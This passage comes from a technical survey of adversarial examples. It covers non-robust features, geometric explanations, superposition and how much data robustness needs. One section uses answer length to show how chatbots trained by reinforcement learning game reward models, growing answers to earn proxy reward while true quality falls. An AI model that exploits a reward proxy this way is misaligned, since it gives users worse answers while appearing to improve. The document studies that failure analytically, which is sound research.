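The changes in step 3 might also carry traces of the visible, robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. Trained on the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Guessing would give 10%, so leaked features account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. The true share could be larger, because ten linear features may not capture all of the leakage.

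Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and explain how the leak happens. With random target classes, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, so even a slight push towards the target class creates a small correlation that a network can learn. With next-class labels, the visible features still match the original class, and a small change can't reverse that, so they mislead the new network. Goh's test supports this, because his linear classifier got only 6.81% on the next-class version, worse than guessing. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the 43.7% result, which is the one to rely on.

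*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), by contrast, shows that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. Nakkiran changed images to fool one network while ten others, identical except for their random starting weights, still classified them correctly. Ordinary projected gradient steps within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 fooled the target network 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of the attacks also worked on a freshly trained network. His version fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred in only 0.8% of cases. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network learned nothing from the changes and got 2.5% on correct labels.

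Nakkiran built a problem without any fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, with pixels near −1 or +1 and a little noise. A simple linear rule tells them apart even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran gave 10% of 10,000 training images the wrong label and trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

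Engstrom and colleagues answer that they never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing a network's bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples as long as useful but fragile features exist. They add that Nakkiran's non-transferable examples taught a new network nothing, as their explanation of transfer predicts. But his results weaken their claim that networks trained on the next-class images prefer the fragile patterns to the visible ones, for which they cite the 43.7% and 16.2%. In his replication with ordinary L-infinity attacks, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%. The fragile patterns were still useful, but which kind of pattern the network relied on more seems to depend on the attack.

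Crawford and colleagues estimated how many adversarial examples exploit bugs and how many exploit features by training four more copies of each attacked network from different random starts, then measuring how far each adversarial change moved the copies' average answer. A change that hardly moves it exploits a bug of one network, while a change that moves it as far as a real difference in class has altered a feature that all of them use. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, a sizable share of small changes exploited bugs, but beyond a certain size most attacks worked through shared features. Bugs were also easier to undo. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts, 85.7% of adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks went back to the right label, while 95.1% of ordinary ones kept the wrong label. Both explanations are therefore correct for some adversarial examples,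 and a stronger search finds more of those that better-behaved training wouldn't remove. Neither explains why such errors lie near almost every image. Researchers have proposed other causes for that, such as superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions to hold.

### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question what counts as a useful feature, because a pattern that helps one kind of training might be a shortcut peculiar to it. They compared supervised learning, which trains a network on labels, with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered versions of the same picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. With each method, they trained networks on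 images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, then fitted a linear classifier to the learned representations. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on natural images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods.

On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust features 0.307, although the two had scored almost equally well in the original supervised setting (0.854 and 0.823). Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between methods. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the classification loss itself reduced it to 0.78%.

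This is good evidence that non-robust features aren't general facts about what pictures show. It is weaker evidence against using those features to explain adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label over D, and Li and colleagues confirm that a network trained on labels can exploit these features. Engstrom and colleagues also said in 2019 that a dataset can contain such features without every model learning them. The narrower claim, that networks trained on labels can exploit these features, matters most for anyone building a proxy, because engineers fit reward models to human preference labels by supervised learning, which rewards such shortcuts.

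Li and colleagues also weaken the evidence from the first experiment. Under AutoAttack, a stricter set of attacks, a network trained on the filtered images was only 12.37% accurate at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They conclude that vulnerability comes from the model as well as the data.

### Answer length as a proxy for quality

Training for average accuracy rewards anything that correlates with the label over D, including a correlate that holds only while nothing optimizes against it. In preference data for chatbots, the best-known example is answer length, which Gao and colleagues gave. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs. A proxy that always picks the longer answer is therefore 58% accurate on those pairs without considering their content. Longer answers are often more complete, so part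 of the correlation is real. Part of it may be a mistake by the judges, who, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), may unconsciously take length as a sign of quality.

To see what optimization does to a real correlation, suppose that the judges make no mistakes and that an answer of w words has true quality

$$U = s-0.1\left(\frac{w-300}{100}\right)^2$$

where s covers everything except length and varies from answer to answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following a Gaussian distribution. The ideal length is 300 words. Ordinary answers have either 100 or 200 words, and each pair in the preference data contains one of each. The longer answer has an advantage of 0.3 from its length, while the difference between two values of s has a standard deviation of √2. The longer answer is therefore better with probability Φ(0.3/√2), or about 58%, where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian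 distribution. The proxy V = w has 58% accuracy on the training pairs and would have 58% on any number of fresh ones, so it has no generalization gap.

For a pair of answers, let f be +1 if the first is longer and −1 if it isn't, and let y be +1 if the first is better and −1 if it isn't. Then f is what Ilyas and colleagues call a ρ-useful feature, with ρ = 0.17. But a chatbot can change f just by writing more words.

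Now train a chatbot to maximize V, with a limit of 1,000 words per answer:

| Length in words, which is also the proxy's score | Average true quality | Chance of being better than a 200-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.4 | 42% |
| 200 | −0.1 | 50% |
| 300 | 0 | 53% |
| 400 | −0.1 | 50% |
| 600 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 1,000 | −4.9 | 0.03% |

Longer answers are better at first. Past 300 words, quality falls while the score keeps rising, so training continues until answers reach 1,000 words. Past about 460 words, the chatbot's answers are worse than the average ordinary answer, whose quality is −0.25. The engineers could not have seen this in the preference data, which contains no answer above 200 words.

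### Estimation error and broken correlation

An ordinary estimation error, by contrast, comes from having too few examples, and more examples of the same kind remove it. If the engineers had only 25 preference pairs, the shorter answer would win most of them by chance about one time in five, and they would fit a proxy that prefers short answers. With 1,000 pairs, the chance of this mistake would be less than one in ten million.

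More examples of the same kind don't help with the chatbot that writes 1,000 words. They only make the 58% estimate more precise. They even make the engineers more likely to reward length, because with 25 pairs there was a one-in-five chance that they wouldn't reward it at all.

If the proxy were fitted to unlimited draws from D, its estimation errors would disappear, but the correlations that break under optimization would remain, because using them is the right way to predict the label on D. The fragile image features of Ilyas and colleagues are such correlations, since they still predicted labels on new photographs. Nakkiran's black and white squares are closer to estimation error, because the network had fitted mistakes in its training labels. One proxy can have both problems, and a held-out test set drawn from D can detect only the estimation error.

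Experiments on chatbots fit the first part of the length table fairly well. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot on questions from WebGPT, a set of human-rated long answers. Reinforcement learning against a reward model increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among answers of similar length. They then replaced the reward model with a score that depended only on how close an answer came to a target of 156 tokens. Simulated judges preferred the chatbot trained on this score to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on the real reward model.

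So a moderate push on length seemed to help, though Singhal and colleagues caution that the simulated judges may themselves favour long answers. When they removed the penalty for straying from the original chatbot, the length-only version's answers grew from 118 to 167 tokens on average, and its win rate fell to 53%. That is a small difference on 500 questions, but it is in the direction the table suggests.

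Fixing the problem takes data in which length varies but quality stays the same. Singhal and colleagues tried an easier substitute, rebalancing the existing preference pairs so that longer answers did not win more often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that much of its small advantage over guessing had come from length. Dropping a fragile feature can lower accuracy on D because the feature was informative there.

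*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a more direct test, comparing a short correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect one for each of a set of maths questions. The two correct answers should get the same score. An older reward model scored the wordy answer higher, while some of the best recent ones penalize it, which an optimizer could exploit by writing answers that are too short.

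## Why errors lie close to almost every input

Almost every photograph has a damaging change close to it, and that change can be very small. Fragile features don't explain this. The usual explanations are geometric and depend on images having many dimensions (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Tiny changes to many numbers can add up to a large change in the output, and even a low error rate on noisy images means that errors must lie near most of those images. A more recent proposal attributes the errors to the way networks pack features into their internal layers.

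### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the d numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker may change each number by ε. The most damaging choice is to push every number in the direction that its weight makes harmful. If the weights have an average size of m, the total moves by εmd. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of equal size the total typically moves by only εm√d. The ratio between the two is

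$$\frac{\varepsilon m d}{\varepsilon m\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{d}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, random changes would have to be 55 times as large as a well-aimed change to have the same effect if the weights are all the same size, or about 44 times as large if the weights follow a bell curve. At 55 times, matching a well-aimed change of 8/255 would take random changes of 1.7 times the whole pixel range. This is how a network can classify heavily noisy digits correctly and still fail on a much smaller change that a search has found, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

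The same factor applies to L2 distance, whatever the weights, because a random direction in d dimensions typically has 1/√d of its length along any one chosen direction. An image of length 30 therefore typically lies only about 0.5 from the boundary of a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights and no constant term. Crossing that boundary isn't always a mistake. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, when the correct rule is also linear, an adversarial example exists if the image lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's.

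Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the harmful direction. They also trained a deeper digit network on images with random noise of the same size. Depending on the kind of noise, it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise. Random noise has no tendency to line up with the weights, so training on it does little to protect a network against changes that do.

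Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because engineers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. The success of their fast gradient sign method supports this. The method takes a single step, which is guaranteed to be the most damaging step of its size only if the loss is linear in the image, yet it raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to 87.15%.

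*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption more directly. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. In the experiments, they lay in different ones, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. Networks given a form of robust training had fewer boundaries near test images than ordinary networks, although Goodfellow and colleagues had expected resistance to come from nonlinearity. So the linear explanation is at best an approximation. But many small changes can still add up without exact linearity, as long as the loss keeps rising as they combine.

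### From errors in noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate nearby errors to something much easier to measure. Take an image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is then exactly

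$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative Gaussian distribution, and is negative when μ is below one half. The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions, because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations away.

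The length of the whole noise vector does depend on the number of dimensions. It is about σ√d, or 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. At this noise level the distances are:

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance from the image to the nearest error, linear classifier |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
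| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

With an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the input than a typical noisy copy is. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only about doubles that distance. To keep every error outside the usual L2 limit of 0.5, a linear classifier would need an error rate in this noise below about one in 3.5 million. Engineers have not come close to that rate. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

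For classifiers that aren't linear, Ford and colleagues turn to a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. It belongs to a group of results known as concentration of measure, which describe how, in many dimensions, most of the probability lies close to any set that isn't too small. Suppose that the classifier's errors have probability μ under the noise, with μ below one half. They may form any shape at all, and still

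$$\text{median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error}\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The two sides are equal if the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, so this arrangement keeps errors as far away as possible.

The theorem limits how far the median noisy copy is from the nearest error, but it doesn't limit that distance for the original image. A classifier could be right at every point within about 5.7 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that ball. The median noisy copy would be 5.54 from the image and 0.17 from the nearest error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. The original image would still be about 5.7 from any error. Applying the limit to the original image requires a boundary that is roughly flat near it, and only experiments can show whether real networks have one.

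For the most part, a neural network's nearest errors seem to be about as far away as a linear classifier's would be at the same error rate in noise. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient steps. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with errors farther away than predicted. The prediction can be well off for a single image. A network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies an error of that kind at a distance of 0.25. The search found one at 0.19, but it also found an image at 0.024 that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

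Ford and colleagues also report an exception, Mądry and colleagues' hardened digit classifier, which resists small changes but is less accurate under noise than an ordinary classifier (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes without improving the rest of the function. The noise results also assume that noise never changes the correct label, which is false once the noise is heavy enough to hide the object.

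### How natural images escape the theorems

Gaussian noise fits the theorem by construction. To conclude anything about natural images themselves, we would need a similar theorem about D. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, prove one for an artificial problem with 500 dimensions, in which a classifier must say whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. If it errs on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

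$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{500}}$$

On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 if the error rate is 1%, and about 0.23 if it is one in ten million. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained a network on 50 million points to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, the inner one of radius 1. The network then made no mistakes on 20 million new points. A search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors in problems with fewer than 100 dimensions.

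A simpler network shows how training produces such errors. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if the coefficients for all 500 axes fall within a certain range. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues still estimate the error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, because the effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a typical point. When they started a network at a solution with no errors, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again. With 50 million training points, the same type of network reached a perfect solution. The geometry therefore puts any remaining errors close to most inputs, but it doesn't make errors inevitable.

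Other theorems cover data spread over a sphere, a ball or a cube. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), they show that if such a space is divided into a few sizable regions, most points lie near a region other than their own, however the division is made. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) points out that these theorems define an error in different ways. Some count any nearby change in the classifier's answer, even if the correct answer changes too. Others compare the classifier's answer with the correct answer at the altered input, which is closer to the kind of error that matters for a proxy. One result of the second kind is that when all strings of n bits are equally likely, an adversary who can flip a number of bits proportional to √n can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%.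 For 3,072 bits, about 65 flips are enough.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the first kind of definition and treat images as points in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from this class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

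$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U is the class's highest density divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the cube. If the class were spread evenly, U would be 1, and at least 93% of its images would either be misclassified already or lie within 0.5 of an image that the classifier labels differently.

Natural images are far from evenly spread. If a class used only half the range of each pixel, U would be at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, which isn't much less than the distance between two images of random noise. Photographs are even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated data can escape the bound. They reply that one could add a little noise to spread the images out before attacking them,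 but the conclusion then applies to the noisy images.

They also show that more dimensions alone don't make a problem harder. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the image's length as a vector and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier. The difficulty seems to depend on how varied the images are. The enlarged digits have 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10 images, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training.

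Gilmer and colleagues provide the best evidence that geometry alone doesn't explain the errors of real networks. They constructed a set that contains 1% of handwritten digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. The set is everything past a cutoff along the direction in which digits vary most, and it can be this far away because digits vary much more in some directions than others. A classifier could therefore be wrong on 1% of digits and still have its errors far from most of them. The convolutional network they trained was wrong on only 0.7% of digits, but its nearest error was on average 1.3 away from a digit, so something about how networks learn must account for the difference.

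### Interference between stored features

Superposition is one possible explanation for why errors lie close to almost every input. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature, such as the presence of fur, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 80 dimensions has room for only 80 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more features than that, which is called superposition, some directions must overlap. A network that reads one feature will then also pick up part of any active features that overlap with it. This interference causes little error on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at a time.

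If 400 features share 80 dimensions as evenly as possible, any two overlap by about 0.1, some positively and some negatively. When an ordinary image activates ten other features with strength 1, they typically change the reading of a given feature by about 0.3, because many of their contributions cancel. The network can learn to ignore readings below 1, so this interference will almost never affect its output. But suppose an attacker can change all 399 other features by only 0.05 each, choosing the direction of each change so that the contributions have the same sign. Together they change the reading by 399 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 2, which is above the threshold. Small changes add up here as they do in a linear classifier, and an attacker can repeat this at each layer of the network.

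Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition, the storing of more features than dimensions, by changing how often each feature is zero, since networks store more features when few are active at once. Vulnerability to attack rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks designed around the known features. It dipped at one point, where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The resulting networks were often harder to attack than this reduction alone would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

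Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect evidence in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. Rebuilding should be harder when more features overlap. For the same number of active features, it was more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. In the last layer they examined, attacks with projected gradient steps raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks barely changed it. Both results fit the theory, but any unusual image might activate more features, whether or not interference is what fools the network.

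Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a sharper prediction, about the exact form of the attack. Their small network maps an input x to a short list of numbers Wx, then scores each class c by multiplying that list by a vector w_c and adding up. Among changes of a fixed L2 length, the one that most raises class k's score relative to class j's is

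$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

If the class vectors overlap, this change also alters the evidence for classes unrelated to j or k, so it looks arbitrary to a person. Projected gradient search found almost the same changes without using the formula. The cosine similarity between the search's changes and the formula's, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

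The geometry also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the training data pushed separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features. This gives a concrete reason for the transfer that Ilyas and colleagues attributed to shared features. In CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer before the final scores, attacks matched the pattern of overlap more closely as that layer became narrower. But robustness stayed low and roughly constant, which suggests that interference in that layer affected the form of the attacks more than their success rate.

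In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that controlled experiments link overlapping features to vulnerability, but they consider it unresolved how common this mechanism is in deep networks in general, or whether vulnerability requires it. They point out that nobody has tested what else might make the robust ResNet18 networks easier to rebuild. They also describe work by Bereska and colleagues, who used a different measure of a network's effective number of features and found that the number can rise with adversarial training when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity.

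Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and the linear digit classifier shows that it isn't necessary. That model uses a single direction, so no other features can interfere, yet small changes to its inputs raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

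## How much more data robustness needs

Enough data can eliminate a network's errors near ordinary inputs, as it did for Gilmer and colleagues' simpler sphere classifier, which was trained on 50 million points. Schmidt and colleagues asked how much more data this takes than ordinary accuracy. They found the answer, up to constant and logarithmic factors, for a classification problem simple enough to analyse.

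### Learning from one example

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input is a list of d numbers. Each input is θ if its label is +1, or −θ if its label is −1, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each number. The learner doesn't know θ, which is fixed. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, while σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). A learner can multiply each training input by its label, average the results into a list of weights w, and label a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of its numbers.

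With high probability, a single training example makes this classifier at least 99% accurate. Now let an attacker change every number by up to ε. For ε up to a quarter, the same method reaches 99% accuracy under attack with a number of examples of the order of ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error of any method is almost one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label. The number n of examples that robustness needs therefore satisfies

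$$\frac{c}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\;\le\;c'$$

The square root of d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. The constants c and c′ are unspecified, so these values indicate how the need for data grows with d but can't be used to calculate how many examples to collect.

It is easy to calculate a particular case directly. Take inputs of CIFAR-10 size, a centre whose entries are all +1 or −1, noise with σ = 4.8, and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5:

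| Training examples | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 14 | over 99.99% | 99% |

When the inputs are the size of the larger picture and the noise is raised until one example again gives 99% ordinary accuracy, robustness to the same attack takes about 50 examples.

Robustness needs more data because an attacker can exploit the learner's errors in a way that random noise does not. With one example, each weight is the true entry, +1 or −1, plus an error almost five times that size. On an ordinary input, the true entries add 3,072 to the weighted sum in the correct direction. The products of errors and noise have random signs, so they mostly cancel and typically come to about 1,300. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε = 0.5 can make all the changes add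 up, shifting the sum by 0.5 times the total size of the weights, or about 6,000. To make this harmless, the learner has to shrink the error in each weight to roughly 1/ε. Averaging n examples reduces the error from σ to σ/√n, so n must be around ε²σ², and σ² can be as large as a constant times √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

The proof that every other algorithm also needs this extra data treats θ as a random draw from a bell curve. After n examples, the best guess at θ has entries with a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). If every entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole guess from each input labelled +1 and add it to each input labelled −1. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier trained on those examples is wrong half the time on average. The logarithm comes from requiring the largest of the d entries to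 be below ε. The attack makes the same change to every input in a class and works against every classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples transfer between classifiers in this model, as they do between neural networks.

Schmidt and colleagues point out that the bound may not apply to real images. The noise in real images may be much smaller than the model assumes, or a network's design may build in useful knowledge about θ.

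### When rounding removes the penalty

The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data and the type of classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every number in an input is −1 or +1 and matches the corresponding number in the class centre with probability ½ + τ, where τ is small. One example again gives 99% accuracy if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), and a linear classifier again needs about √d times as many examples to be robust. If the attacker can change each number by more than 3τ, every linear classifier gets at least a sixth of the inputs wrong under attack, however much data it was trained on.

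But the learner can also round each number to −1 or +1 before adding them up. An attacker who changes each number by less than 1 can't change its sign, so rounding restores the original input. One example is then enough for 99% robust accuracy too. Rounding can't remove the need for more data in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there covers every algorithm.

Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding layer at the front of a digit classifier greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. They suspect that many successful defences on digits rely on this effect, and Mądry and colleagues' hardened digit classifier seemed to have learned to round. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

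They also trained networks on random subsets of three image collections, and needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without it. The clearest case was SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house-number digits, where ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. Their 2018 CIFAR-10 network classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, which was then the best published result under attack. The network had fitted its training images even under attack, so it was large enough to be robust on those, but its robustness did not carry over to new images.

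### Worst-case data and particular data

Learning theorists more often ask how many examples are enough for any distribution, given the family of classifiers the learner considers. For ordinary learning, this number grows in proportion to the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) describes a result about robust learning that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019. For some families with a VC dimension of only 1, no method that must return a member of the family can learn to be robust, however many examples it has, even though a perfectly robust member exists. Adversarial training returns a member of the family, so it can fail for this reason. A method that combines several members can succeed, but the best upper bound at the time on the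 number of examples it needs grew exponentially with the VC dimension.

Montasser has now removed the exponential dependence on VC dimension, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) did so independently at nearly the same time in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both approaches use bagging, which trains many robust classifiers on random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote. A single classifier may make a mistake somewhere near almost every input, but classifiers trained on different samples tend to make their mistakes in different places, and an attacker must find one altered input that fools at least half of them. The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, in the worst case over distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

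This is compatible with the √d gap, which Hanneke and Shaeiri describe as specific to a distribution. A worst-case guarantee must cover data on which ordinary learning is already hard, which for linear classifiers means needing a number of examples proportional to d. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs only one example, so robust learning can need √d times as many and still be well within the worst-case figure. An engineer with a particular dataset may therefore still need many more examples for robustness. In their survey *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) describe a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on when to expect this. For linear classifiers, the gap between robust and ordinary learning grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the permitted change is about as large as the distance between classes, and disappears when the change is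 much smaller.

Bagging can also require a lot of computation. Montasser proves that for some families with a VC dimension of v, any method that relies on repeated robust training needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, however much data it has. That is about two million runs for v = 20, while ordinary learning needs only three. For many common families, robust learning needs far fewer runs than this bound, and for linear classifiers the number is only proportional to v.

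Some of the extra data may be needed only because the classifier must withstand every permitted change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* considers classifiers that must withstand all but a small share of the permitted changes. For some families of classifiers, this takes no more data than ordinary learning, even when the share is tiny. Such classifiers would do well against random noise, but a search looks for exactly the changes they are allowed to fail on.

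### More images, real and generated

Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. In the Gaussian model, one labelled example gives a classifier that is right 99% of the time. The learner can use this classifier to label any number of further inputs, and averaging these examples gives nearly the same weights as averaging correctly labelled ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues developed this idea in 2019.

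Image generators are another source of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that used up to 50 million generated images, a thousand times the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. By 2023, this approach had raised robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255 to about 71%. The benefit depends on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

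More adversarial training on the same images can make a network less robust on new images, even as its loss on the attacked training images keeps falling. Rice and colleagues reported this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. An engineer who watched only the training loss would think the network was still improving.

The network may also need to be larger. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a line of work, including a 2021 paper by Bubeck and Sellke, showing that a network can need extra parameters to fit the training examples smoothly, so that a small change in the input can't change the output much. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among many classifiers may provide extra capacity in a similar way, but don't claim a formal equivalence.

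### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how network size, the number of images and image quality combine. They carried out 238 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, and for their forecasts they used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the loss on test images, including this one:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E$$

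Here N is the number of parameters, n is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images, and it is lower when the generated images are better.

Under the formula, parameters and images should increase at about the same rate when the images are good. By this standard, the previous record holder had too many parameters and too few images. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, gained a point of robust accuracy. The best network in the study was trained on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. Its robust accuracy was about 27 points above the 47% reached in 2018 with one ten-thousandth as many images, though larger networks and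 better training methods account for part of the gain. Each adversarial training step also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because of the ten-step search for the worst input.

The formula predicts that further gains will be slow and that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Training their best network took a little over 10^21. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so it could easily be far off, and a better training method would change it. It is still good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method isn't practical.

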